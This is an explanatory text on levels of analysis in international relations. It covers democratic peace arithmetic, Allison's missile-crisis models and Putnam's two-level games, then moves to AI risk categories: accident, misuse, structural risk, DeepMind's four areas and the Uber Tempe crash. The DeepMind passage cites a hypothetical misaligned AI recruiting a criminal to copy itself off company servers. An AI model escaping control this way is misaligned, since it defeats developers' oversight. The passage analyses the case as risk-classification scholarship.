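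The result for pairs is much firmer. Democracy Action Lab cites a 2021 analysis by Kosuke Imai and James Lo, which found that an unmeasured factor would have to be 47 times more common in democratic pairs than in others to explain the pattern. By their measure, this makes the democratic peace five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. But even perfect evidence about pairs would not settle whether a world with more democracies has fewer wars.

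Zeev Maoz came to see the mismatch between the findings for pairs of states and for the international system as "a serious problem". Ray disagreed, because he saw no logical reason to expect the relationship between democracy and peace to be the same at each level. If democracies fight as often as other states but never fight one another, the correlation could be zero among states, perfect among pairs, and negative for the system.

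### Ten states and three levels of risk

Gleditsch and Hegre (1997), in *Peace and Democracy*, observed that most scholars had assumed the answer for the system based on findings about pairs or states. Gleditsch and Hegre instead derived it from the assumptions that democracies never fight one another and that they take part in war as often as other states. They argued that a mixed pair (one democracy and one autocracy) must then be more likely to fight than a pair of autocracies. As the number of democracies grows, the amount of war should therefore follow a parabola, first rising and then falling.

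Suppose a system has ten states, which form 45 pairs. With invented rates, a pair of one democracy and one autocracy has a 3% chance of going to war each year, a pair of autocracies has a 2% chance, and a pair of democracies has none. The expected number of wars in the system each year is the number of pairs of each kind times their risk, added together. Three democracies and seven autocracies form 21 mixed pairs and 21 pairs of autocracies, so the expected number is 21 × 0.03 + 21 × 0.02 = 1.05.

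| Democracies | Democratic pairs | Mixed pairs | Autocratic pairs | Expected wars a year | Expected wars for each democracy | Expected wars for each autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0.90 | – | 0.18 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

An autocracy that becomes a democracy changes the risk in all nine of its pairs. Each pair with a remaining autocracy becomes mixed, so its risk rises from 2% to 3%. Each pair with an existing democracy becomes fully democratic, so its risk falls from 3% to zero. The first country to democratise is paired with nine autocracies, so it adds 0.09 expected wars a year. The fourth is paired with six autocracies and three democracies, so it adds 0.06 and removes 0.09, which lowers the total, as does each later democratisation.

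With three democracies, every state in the example, democratic or not, can expect 0.21 wars a year. Researchers could reach three different conclusions, all correct, depending on what they compared. Comparing states would show no difference between the two kinds of government, comparing pairs of states would show that democracies never fight each other, and comparing this system with a system of ten autocracies would show more war in the system with democracies.

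Even the comparison between democracies and autocracies depends on how many of each the system contains. A lone democracy among nine autocracies can expect 0.27 wars a year, against 0.19 for each autocracy. With five democracies, each autocracy can expect more wars than each democracy. The risk of war for each kind of pair is the same throughout, so the reversal comes only from the numbers of each kind of state.

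The same arithmetic gives a simple version of Gleditsch and Hegre's result about mixed pairs. Let there be *d* democracies and *a* autocracies, and let *m* be the yearly risk for a mixed pair and *q* the risk for a pair of autocracies. Each democracy can expect *am* wars, and each autocracy can expect *dm* + (*a* − 1)*q*. If these are equal, then

*m*/*q* = (*a* − 1)/(*a* − *d*)

With seven autocracies and three democracies, the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, which matches the invented rates of 3% and 2%. The ratio is greater than one whenever there are at least two democracies and they are in the minority. Once half the states are democracies, the two kinds of state can be equally warlike only if autocracies also stop fighting each other. Gleditsch reports that some studies found democracies somewhat less involved in war during and after the Cold War. One would expect a change in that direction as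 the number of democracies grew, though much else changed in those years.

This calculation is a translation in Singer's sense, because it is a stated rule for getting from claims about pairs to a claim about the system. It works only if the risk for each kind of pair stays fixed as the number of democracies changes, and if every war is between just two states. In practice, one war can involve dozens of pairs. Most wars are also between neighbours, so a democracy's effect depends on where it is. For this reason, Gleditsch thought a regional view was probably more useful. He suggested that further democratisation might reduce war in Europe, while new democracies in the Middle East might provoke attacks.

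### Conflicting results for the system

Researchers who looked for the parabola in historical data got different results. Gleditsch compared the share of democracies with the share of countries at war from 1816 to 2002 and saw "tentative support" for a rise in war followed by a fall. Among the other attempts Ray reviews, Paul Senese found in 1997, against his own expectations, that a higher proportion of democracies might lead to more conflict. Maoz found in 2001 that conflict declined as more democracies had regular dealings with one another, for example because they were in the same region.

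*Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics* (Mitchell, Gates and Hegre 1999) starts from the same reasoning about pairs as Gleditsch and Hegre. The paper found no parabola, but it found that democracy became more strongly associated with less war over time. Ray notes that its statistical technique made it hard to detect a period in which democracy and war rose together, so this result is weak evidence against the parabola.

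Mark Crescenzi and Andrew Enterline's 1999 study helps to explain the disagreement. They had to decide how democratic a country must be to count as a democracy, which countries belong to which region, what periods to compare and how long to wait for an effect. They conceded that many of these choices were essentially arbitrary. According to Ray, their results changed or disappeared nearly every time they moved to another region or period. They counted a country as a democracy if it scored above 3 on a scale from −10 to 10. Ray required at least 6 in his own analysis, so a country that scored 5 would count as a democracy only in their study.

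Ray thought all these studies had a more basic fault, because they started from the idea that democracies behave differently and then measured conflict in a way that hid who had attacked whom. He compared this to studying "crime involvement" without distinguishing criminals from victims. Ray also describes how total conflict could fall as democracies spread, even if peace between democracies were not the reason. Democracies might quarrel more among themselves as the autocracies that once united them disappear, while the remaining autocracies, now outnumbered, might stop fighting one another.

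To avoid this problem, Ray recommended studying directed pairs, in which A's conduct towards B and B's conduct towards A are separate observations. In his preliminary analysis of all independent states from 1816 to 1992, democracies were less likely than autocracies to start wars against democracies, but about as likely to start wars against autocracies. Autocracies attacked other autocracies more often than they attacked democracies.

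These results cast doubt on the premise behind the parabola, although Ray says only that they reveal limits to the idea that mixed pairs are especially prone to conflict. If a democracy attacks an autocracy about as often as another autocracy would, but the autocracy attacks the democracy less often than it would attack another autocracy, a mixed pair should have fewer attacks in total than a pair of autocracies. In the ten-state example, lowering the risk for a mixed pair from 3% to 2% is enough to remove the initial rise. Three democracies would then reduce the expected number of wars from 0.90 to 0.84.

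Other evidence supports the premise. *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem* covers the same years as Ray's analysis and reports more conflict in mixed pairs than in either democratic or autocratic pairs. That study was limited to major powers and counted disputes as well as wars, while Ray counted decisions to start a war or enter one already under way. Both results may therefore be correct, but it is unclear which one a model of the whole system should use.

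The assumption of fixed risks is also in dispute. Some scholars have argued that the democratic peace weakened as democracy became more common. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, in *The Democratic Peace*, replied that with corrected data, pairs of democracies had become more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816. If either side is right, a researcher cannot get the curve for the system by multiplying changing numbers of pairs by constant risks.

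Ray proposed a way to tell a real effect of the system from simple arithmetic. A researcher would calculate how many wars to expect from the number of pairs of each kind, then check whether the actual number differed. In the example, the number of mixed pairs grows from 21 to 25 as the democracies increase from three to five, so wars in mixed pairs should rise from 0.63 to 0.75 a year even if the risk for each pair stays at 3%. If the figure rose to 1.00 instead, the risk for each mixed pair would have risen to 4%, perhaps because democracies grow more assertive when they are numerous. Ray held that studies of the system add to knowledge only if they find an effect like this, which nobody could have calculated from the pairs.

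### Which conclusions carry over

Some conclusions carry over from one unit to another. Ray's example is the claim that no democracy ever starts a war. If that is true, no democracy ever starts a war against another democracy. Since someone has to start a war, two democracies will never fight each other unless a third party draws them in.

An average for one kind of state does not carry over to pairs of states in this way. If democracies start as many wars as autocracies do, they might spread their attacks evenly over all kinds of state or attack only autocracies. Similarly, the rule that democracies never fight each other implies a world without war between states only if every state is a democracy, because the rule does not cover other pairs.

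Even then, the claim that democracies never fight each other has to hold without exception. Gleditsch says that there are few if any clear cases of war between democracies, and one borderline case is Britain's declaration of war on Finland in the Second World War, which led to no fighting between them. Suppose that a pair of democracies has a 0.1% chance of war each year instead of none. That is a thirtieth of the risk for a mixed pair in the example, but 45 democratic pairs would still produce a war about every 22 years.

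The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about a group's members from evidence about groups. Robinson, whose work on ecological correlations Moul drew on, gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 American census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy (a correlation of about −0.53), but individuals born abroad were somewhat more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of about 0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

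The opposite mistake, the fallacy of composition, is to assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. One spectator at a football match can see better by standing up, but if everyone stands, hardly anyone sees better. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a group of AI agents is safe because each agent is safe on its own.

Both mistakes are possible with the ten states. A historian who saw expected wars rise from 0.90 to 1.05 as three countries democratised might conclude that democracies were more warlike than autocracies. That would be an ecological fallacy, because each democracy in that system can expect as many wars as each autocracy. Another historian, who knew only that democracies never fight each other, might conclude that three democracies must make the system more peaceful than none, which would be a fallacy of composition. Moul similarly argued that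 a researcher who studies only the system can never discover that a relationship among states is zero.

An inference across levels may still be sound if a rule supports it. For war deaths, the rule is addition. The risks in the example can also be added, once someone has counted the pairs. The fallacy is to infer from parts to whole, or from whole to parts, without knowing how one depends on the other.

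### Agents and structures

Scholars have disagreed about whether the level-of-analysis problem is the same as the agent-structure problem, which concerns how actors and their social surroundings shape each other. Alexander Wendt brought the agent-structure problem into international relations in 1987. He argued that states and the system of states help to make each other what they are. A state is sovereign partly because other states recognise it, and a system of sovereign states exists only as long as its members keep behaving like sovereigns. Martin Hollis and Steve Smith treated the two problems as closely connected. Yurdusev reports that they set out a series of contests between system and state, state and bureaucracy, and bureaucracy and individual. Wendt objected that the level-of-analysis problem concerns what drives the behaviour of an actor whose existence everyone takes for granted,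 whereas the agent-structure problem concerns what the actors are. Hollis and Smith replied that nobody can weigh a system's influence on its members without some view of what both are. Wendt's distinction works for the example of ten states, where the number of democracies is given. It is harder to maintain if Owen is right that peace depends on whether countries perceive each other as liberal. According to Gleditsch, American decision-makers did not perceive Spain as a democracy when they went to war with it in 1898, although Spain had an elected parliament. If being a democracy in the relevant sense depends partly on other countries' opinions, a researcher cannot classify the states first and study their relations afterwards.

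## The individual and bureaucratic levels

Singer had allowed for levels other than the system and the state, and Waltz's first image already covered individuals. But that image concerns human nature, which all people share, so it cannot explain why one president would choose war where another would not. Neither scheme had a separate level for the ministries, armed services and committees through which a government acts. Over the next fifteen years, scholars filled both gaps.

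### Rosenau's ranking and Jervis's test

In a 1966 essay, "Pre-theories and Theories of Foreign Policy", the political scientist James Rosenau divided the causes of a country's foreign policy into five groups:

- idiosyncratic causes, such as a leader's values, talents and experience
- role causes, meaning whatever the job demands of anyone who holds it
- governmental causes, such as the division of power between a president and a legislature
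- societal causes, such as national values or the degree of industrialisation
- systemic causes, which come from outside the country, such as its neighbours' actions

Rosenau's main addition was to separate the person from the office they hold. One of his examples was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which the United States sponsored in 1961, soon after John F. Kennedy became president. If any president would have approved the invasion, the cause lay in the office or the circumstances. If Richard Nixon, who had narrowly lost the election, would have refused, then Kennedy himself made the difference.

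Rosenau also thought that a list of causes was of little use without a ranking of their importance. He sorted countries into eight types by size, wealth and the openness of their politics, and proposed a ranking of the five groups of causes for each type. For example, he expected leaders' personal qualities to matter most in poor countries and the demands of the job to matter most in rich ones. But a ranking does not show how the causes work together. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Robert Putnam (1988) complained that Rosenau's later taxonomy of "linkages" between domestic and international politics had produced little cumulative research.

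In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis made the bureaucracy one of four levels of analysis, alongside the decision-maker, the state and its domestic politics, and the international environment. He also took up Arnold Wolfers's observation that nearly everyone in a burning house will run for the exits, which scholars can explain without studying anyone's personality. By Jervis's test, they need to study individuals' beliefs and personalities only when people in the same position would act differently, perhaps because some of them see a fire and others do not.

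### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy discussed the response for most of a week with a group of advisers called the ExCom, then announced a naval blockade to stop more weapons from arriving. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev soon agreed to withdraw the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) gave three explanations of the blockade, each using a different model of what a government is. He published the study as a journal article in 1969 and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

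Allison compared the problem to watching chess moves on a screen without seeing who makes them. The moves might come from one player with a plan, as most people would assume, from several organisations that each move some of the pieces by routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

In the rational-actor model, the government is like one person who lists the options, works out their consequences and picks the best. The United States had six options. Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union greatly strengthen its nuclear forces and would have made American warnings look empty. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the missile sites. A secret approach to Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, would have been pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have meant fighting some 20,000 Soviet soldiers. An air strike might have missed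 some missiles, and it would have resembled Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A blockade was firmer than diplomacy and less violent than a strike. It also left Khrushchev to decide whether his ships would turn back, and any clash would happen in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was much stronger.

In the organisational model, the government is a loose alliance of large organisations, and leaders mostly choose among existing routines. Allison used this model to explain why Kennedy had to decide when he did. An agent saw a missile on 12 September, and the report took the usual nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On 4 October a committee decided to send a plane over western Cuba, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force quarrelled over whose pilots should fly it, and the successful flight did not take place until 14 October. Kennedy later said that with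 less time to deliberate he would probably have chosen less prudently.

Routines also limited Kennedy's choices. He and most of the ExCom first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead adapted an existing plan for a massive attack that also targeted airports and storage depots. Its planners thought they needed extensive bombing because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, analysts found that moving a missile took six days, so a limited strike became a real option.

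The Navy had its own routines for running a blockade. When McNamara, the defence secretary, asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the admiral in charge waved a book of regulations and shouted, "It's all in there." According to the usual account, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison used the position of the first ship the Navy boarded to calculate that the line had probably not moved, though he admitted his reconstruction was partly speculative.

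In the bargaining model, officials with different jobs and beliefs push for different policies, and the result may be one nobody intended. Congressional elections were due in November, and the Republicans had made Cuba their main issue. Kennedy had replied that there were no offensive missiles on the island and had promised to act if any appeared. When the missiles were found, he was furious with Khrushchev and felt he had to respond. McNamara at first argued that the missiles made little difference, because missiles fired from the Soviet Union could kill Americans just as easily. Once he saw that Kennedy wanted a strong response, he backed the blockade as a fallback.

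Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, opposed a surprise attack on moral grounds, and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen sided with him and McNamara. Kennedy trusted these three advisers most. The air strike's supporters included the military chiefs and the head of the CIA. Allison thought Kennedy rejected the strike only because several such factors happened to coincide, and that it might have gone ahead if any one had been missing.

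### What the three models explain

Allison presented the three accounts as alternative explanations of the same event. They do all concern the conduct of one government, so in the terms of the previous section they share a unit of analysis and differ in their sources of explanation. But "the blockade" covers several questions, and the models are not equally useful for all of them:

| Question | Rational actor | Organisations | Bargaining |
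|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the United States act at all? | The missiles threatened its security and credibility. | – | Kennedy had staked his authority on there being no missiles. |
| Why a blockade and not an air strike? | The blockade carried less risk. | The Air Force offered only a massive strike. | Kennedy's closest advisers united behind the blockade. |
| Why did he decide in late October? | – | Reports and flights took time to arrange. | Officials had been reluctant to risk a spy plane over western Cuba. |
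| Why were the Navy's ships so far out? | – | The Navy followed its own plan. | – |

Only the second question has an answer in every column, and those answers overlap. In the rational-actor account, the risk that a strike would miss some missiles is a reason to reject the strike. In the organisational account, the Air Force's estimate of that risk came from an old plan and a misleading word in a manual. In the bargaining account, supporters of the blockade used the same estimate to raise doubts in Kennedy's mind. Treating these as three separate causes would count one estimate three times. The accounts fit together better as a sequence in which a routine produced the estimate, officials used it in an argument, and the president considered it.

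Allison considered the three models compatible. In his view, each emphasizes some causes and leaves the rest in the background, and a proper synthesis would have to specify which model suits which decisions. He mostly set aside theories of the international system because he wanted to explain what governments do rather than the world conditions that result. Singer's objection to adding statements about states to statements about the system therefore does not apply directly to the three models.

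Still, the models can conflict. Allison considered when a country that is losing a war will surrender. A rational actor should surrender once the expected costs of fighting on exceed the benefits, but he reported that surrender came later than that in all five cases he had examined. One possible reason, under the organisational model, is that armies report too optimistically on their own performance. In the bargaining model, officials whose careers depend on the war seldom admit that it is lost, so peace may come only after others gain power. Because the models give different answers about when a country will surrender, evidence about the timing can count against one of them.

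### Krasner on the president's power

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner called the bureaucratic approach misleading, dangerous and compelling. He thought it misleading because it obscures the president's power. The president appoints department heads, influences their budgets and decides whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took part in the Cuban missile crisis deliberations because his brother wanted him there, not because of his office. When an American plane was shot down during the crisis, ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site, but the president overruled the decision.

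Krasner also attacked the bureaucratic theorists' saying that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials defend the interests of their departments. The military chiefs did call for force, but the defence secretary was among the most cautious members of the ExCom. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured an air strike, had no department to defend. Allison had allowed for such cases by saying that officials also bring personal "baggage" to their jobs. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because its defenders can always attribute an official's departure from the department's line to different baggage.

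Krasner argues that bureaucracies make policy on their own only when the president is not paying attention. The proposed air strike on Cuba is a difficult case for this view, because a president who can overrule any department may still depend on it for the facts. Kennedy paid close attention, and on 21 October he summoned Air Force experts to ask again whether a limited strike was possible. They repeated that they could guarantee no more than 90 per cent success, and a better plan emerged only the following week.

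Krasner argued that the approach was dangerous because it excused leaders. If nobody controls the government, voters have no reason to punish a president for the Vietnam War, and elections are a farce. This is a good reason to be careful about blaming "the bureaucracy", but it does not show that the bureaucratic explanation is false. The explanation also does not necessarily excuse anyone. If Kennedy had relied on a bad Air Force estimate without questioning it, he could still have been responsible for that failure.

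### Bendor and Hammond on the logic of the models

Two decades later, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found it hard to tell what each model assumed. They proposed sorting models of policymaking into twelve types, based on whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several decision-makers share goals, whether decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. The rational-actor model has one perfectly rational decision-maker with complete information. But the organisational and bargaining models could both belong to the same type, with several imperfectly rational decision-makers who have conflicting goals and incomplete information. If so, it is unclear whether an event that fits one counts as evidence against the other.

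Bendor and Hammond thought the rational-actor model was too simple to be a fair rival. It leaves out uncertainty about Soviet motives and the way each side's best move depends on the other's. Suppose the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or refrain. If inspections are close, the Soviet Union would rather refrain. But if it is sure to refrain, close inspections waste money, and if inspections are casual, it would rather install missiles. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each government does best to be unpredictable. Surprise and confusion can therefore arise between two perfectly rational states, even if bureaucracies play no part.

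They also rejected the idea that simple routines make an organisation's behaviour simple. Chess has only six kinds of piece, but the number of possible games is astronomical. A single rule can be enough to produce an irregular pattern. Suppose an agency calculates each year's figure, *x*, from the previous year's:

next *x* = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.4, the next figures are about 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44, 0.91 and 0.29. The agency always follows its rule, but an outsider might think it was choosing at random. Bendor and Hammond used the example to argue that Allison could not infer predictable behaviour from the existence of routines alone. They did not claim that any real agency uses this rule.

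Nor do the limits of individuals automatically become the limits of the organisation. For the Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams work independently on the same key component. If each of *n* teams has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If four teams each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. The organisation is much more reliable than any of its teams, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. It would be a fallacy of composition to assume that an organisation must be as fallible as the people in it, and Bendor and Hammond in effect supply a rule for working out the organisation's reliability from theirs.

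### Firms and markets

Waltz raised a different objection in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that bureaucratic politics is no alternative to a theory that treats states as single actors, just as a theory of the firm is no alternative to a theory of the market. He called treating such theories as alternatives "a mistake no competent economist would make" (quoted in Ray).

If flour becomes more expensive, a theory of the market predicts that the price of bread will rise. The theory assumes that bakers want to make a profit, and it does not need to describe any particular bakery. A theory of the firm might explain why one bakery took six months to change its prices, but one slow bakery is not a reason to give up the prediction about bread. Waltz similarly assumed that states want to survive and used this to explain patterns such as the balance of power, but he did not claim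 to explain why Kennedy chose a blockade.

Ray doubted that economists were as settled on the matter as Waltz suggested. Older economic theory had treated the firm as a "black box" in which everyone does as they are told. From the 1970s, some economists grew dissatisfied with this and began to study incentives inside firms, such as how owners can get managers to act in the owners' interests. Waltz even thought that Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, had confused theories of the firm with theories of the market. Ray accepted that the first are about single firms and the second about how firms interact, but he questioned whether economists had worked out how the two kinds of theory are related.

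In the bread example, if most bakeries are run by managers who care more about sales than profit, the price may rise by less than the market theory predicts. A theory of the firm would then give economists reason to change one of the market theory's assumptions, though it would not replace that theory.

In the late 1950s, American analysts who thought of the Soviet Union as a rational actor expected it to build large numbers of intercontinental missiles quickly, but it did not. Allison pointed out that the Soviet army controlled the missiles until 1960 and was mainly interested in fighting in Europe. The number of missiles was part of the balance of power, which is where a theory of the system begins. Waltz was right that the two theories answer different questions, but one may require the other's answer as an input.

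### Putnam's two-level games

Putnam tried to join domestic and international politics in one account. His main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany and Japan promised measures to speed up their economic growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some powerful officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but they were too weak to get it adopted without foreign pressure. Putnam concluded that neither domestic politics nor international pressure would have been enough alone.

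Earlier scholars had mostly studied how domestic politics shapes foreign policy. Gourevitch's *Second Image Reversed* drew attention to the international sources of domestic politics. Putnam wanted to cover both at once. He pictured a national leader sitting at two tables, with foreign leaders at one and legislators, officials and interest groups at the other. Any deal made at the international table ("Level I") must be ratified at the domestic one ("Level II"), either by a formal vote or by less formal means, such as the cooperation of a trade union or an army. A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that would be ratified at home, and two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

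Suppose that two countries, X and Y, are dividing 100 units of water from a shared river. X's parliament will ratify any treaty that gives X at least 40 units. Y's parliament has nine members, and the smallest shares for Y that they would vote for are 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 50, 55, 60 and 65 units. What Y can accept then depends on how many votes a treaty needs:

| Votes needed in Y | Smallest share Y can accept | Possible shares for X |
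|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 30 | 40 to 70 |
| 6 of 9 | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| 9 of 9 | 65 | None |

Requiring a sixth vote helps Y, because X can no longer push Y below 50 units. If all nine votes are required, no deal is possible, because X would get at most 35. Putnam observed that a small win-set helps in bargaining but makes the talks more likely to fail. He thought this had happened before the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain and Argentina tried several tentative agreements and each failed in one capital or the other.

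Division at home can also make agreement easier. Putnam imagined a country that must choose between treaty A, treaty B and no treaty. Of its voters, 45 per cent would accept only A, 45 per cent would accept only B, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each treaty could win 55 per cent in a vote against no treaty, so the negotiator could offer either one abroad. If 90 per cent would accept only A and 10 per cent would accept either, B would get 10 per cent, and the negotiator would have less room to bargain. A theory that treated each country as a single actor would leave out this difference.

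The water example contains a translation in Singer's sense, from the legislators' preferences to the treaties the two countries could sign. The translation is incomplete because it doesn't determine which of several possible treaties the countries will pick, and it takes the preferences as given, although Putnam recognised that they may change during the talks. He called the two tables a metaphor and said that a testable theory would also need an account of domestic politics, for which Allison's bargaining model was one candidate. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a later collection of case studies, explored the idea in a range of negotiations. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge it.

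### Choosing a scheme

Putnam's levels are places where people bargain, and the same leader sits at both. They are therefore not quite the same as Singer's levels, or Waltz's, or Jervis's. Onuf pointed out that as such schemes multiplied, the problem changed from which level to choose to which scheme of levels to choose. The missile crisis shows how much the schemes differ. One way to classify three of its causes is:

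| Cause | Singer | Waltz | Rosenau | Jervis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kennedy's moral objection to a surprise attack | State | Individual | Idiosyncratic | Decision-maker |
| The Air Force's existing plan | State | State | Governmental | Bureaucracy |
| Voters' concern about Cuba | State | State | Societal | Domestic politics |

Singer's scheme puts all three causes at one level, Waltz's puts them at two, and Rosenau's and Jervis's put them at three. So when a scholar reports that causes at three levels produced the blockade, the number of levels depends partly on the scheme the scholar chose. Onuf thought there was no simple answer to which scheme is best, and asked whether a discipline organised into levels faithfully represents the world it studies.

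## What defines an accident, a misuse or a structural risk

The usual categories of AI risk depend on two different questions. An analyst classifies a harm as an accident or a misuse by asking what somebody intended, and as structural by asking what would have happened if one person or company had acted differently. The categories can overlap, because a harm can be unintended and also be one that no single actor could have prevented.

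### The last step and the slope behind it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in 2019 that focusing on the last step before a harm also narrows the choice of remedies. People who think in terms of accidents and misuse propose ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, which gives governments more places to intervene.

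The two political scientists distinguished the perspectives by the change each one brings to mind. Someone worried about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access to the technology. Someone worried about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that changing one agent could make harm much less likely. The structural perspective instead starts from the assumption that, in many situations, changing one agent would leave the level of risk about the same.

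Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. If one skier had stayed home, another skier or a falling branch might have set it off. The railways of 1914 fit the comparison, at least on the disputed reading they cite, because an investigator looking for the last step before the war would find only governments making largely defensive decisions under uncertainty.

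The comparison concerns the danger on the slope rather than any one avalanche. A skier may have caused the avalanche of 3 February, in the sense that it would not have happened that day without the skier, but the slope might not have been safe all winter even if that skier had stayed away. The difference between causing one avalanche and making the slope dangerous matters a good deal for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example, the Uber crash, though they did not dwell on it.

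### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

The structural perspective covers influence in two directions. In one, AI changes the conditions in which people compete. Examples include the hidden missile submarines described earlier and hacking between states. Governments already feel some pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins, and many analysts worry that AI will increase that pressure by helping attackers more than defenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mentioned monopolies, which could form if AI gives big companies a growing advantage over small ones, and the loss of privacy as personal data becomes easier to collect and sell.

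Existing conditions, such as military competition, shape how people build and use AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at "machine speed". If such a weapon malfunctioned, the result would look like an accident, even though the United States had deployed the weapon because of competition.

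AI's place in the chain of causes differs between two kinds of structural risk. A nuclear war that began because AI had exposed a country's submarines might involve no AI in the fighting, whereas a malfunctioning AI weapon would do the harm itself. Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, called the first kind "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI and the second AI risks with structural causes. Either kind might be called "structural", so a reader cannot tell from that word alone whether AI is the instrument of the harm or part of its background.

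### Google DeepMind's four areas

Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and is one of the authors of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The tests differ somewhat from those of 2019:

| Area of risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. | A user deliberately has the AI do harm, against the developer's intent. |
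| Accident | An AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. | Either misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against the developer's intent) or a mistake (it does not know that its outputs will do harm). |
| Structural | Changing one agent would leave the level of risk about the same. | The harm arises among several actors, and changing one of them would not have prevented it. |

DeepMind's first three risk areas depend on what a user, a developer or an AI system intended or knew. Misuse and misalignment both use the developer's intent as the standard, so neither definition covers a system that does harm because its developer intended it to.

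The paper uses a counterfactual test for structural risks, which are harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". It later describes them as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that work slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them.

The two descriptions do not always agree. The paper's examples at the individual level include AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships. This harm is slow and unintended, but a person may escape it by giving up the companion, so changing one person's behaviour would be enough. A nuclear first strike, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated as a leading example of structural risk, raises the opposite problem. One government's restraint might not remove the danger, but a government that launches missiles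 intends harm, even if it never wanted a war.

The counterfactual is also not enough by itself. Suppose two hackers, unknown to each other, attack the same power grid on the same night, and either attack alone would have caused a blackout. Stopping one hacker would not have prevented the blackout, yet this is plainly misuse. DeepMind's definition avoids the problem by also requiring that the harm come from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems. Whether a harm counts as structural then depends mostly on the meaning of "dynamics", which the paper does not define.

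DeepMind's researchers write that the four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. This combines misalignment with misuse, so the researchers would use the remedies for both.

The paper leaves structural risks out of its scope for practical reasons, which don't imply that these risks are small. The researchers consider them a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach. An AI developer is poorly placed to address them, because they often require new norms or institutions, and people may have to decide politically what counts as a solution. The researchers still expect better alignment techniques to help indirectly, by letting governments hold AI models to loosely worded rules.

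They set mistakes aside for a different reason. They expect testing, gradual release and other ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm unlikely when no adversary is involved. But they name military applications as one of two settings where a mistake could still be disastrous, since competitive pressure could lead armed forces to use AI despite the risks. Such a mistake would have a structural cause, and better testing alone would not remove the pressure to skip the tests.

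### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own sensors and computers, and an Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

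The agency reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. The software predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. |
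| 1.5 | Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The software registered an imminent collision and held back from braking for one second. |
| 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | The pause ended. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel. |

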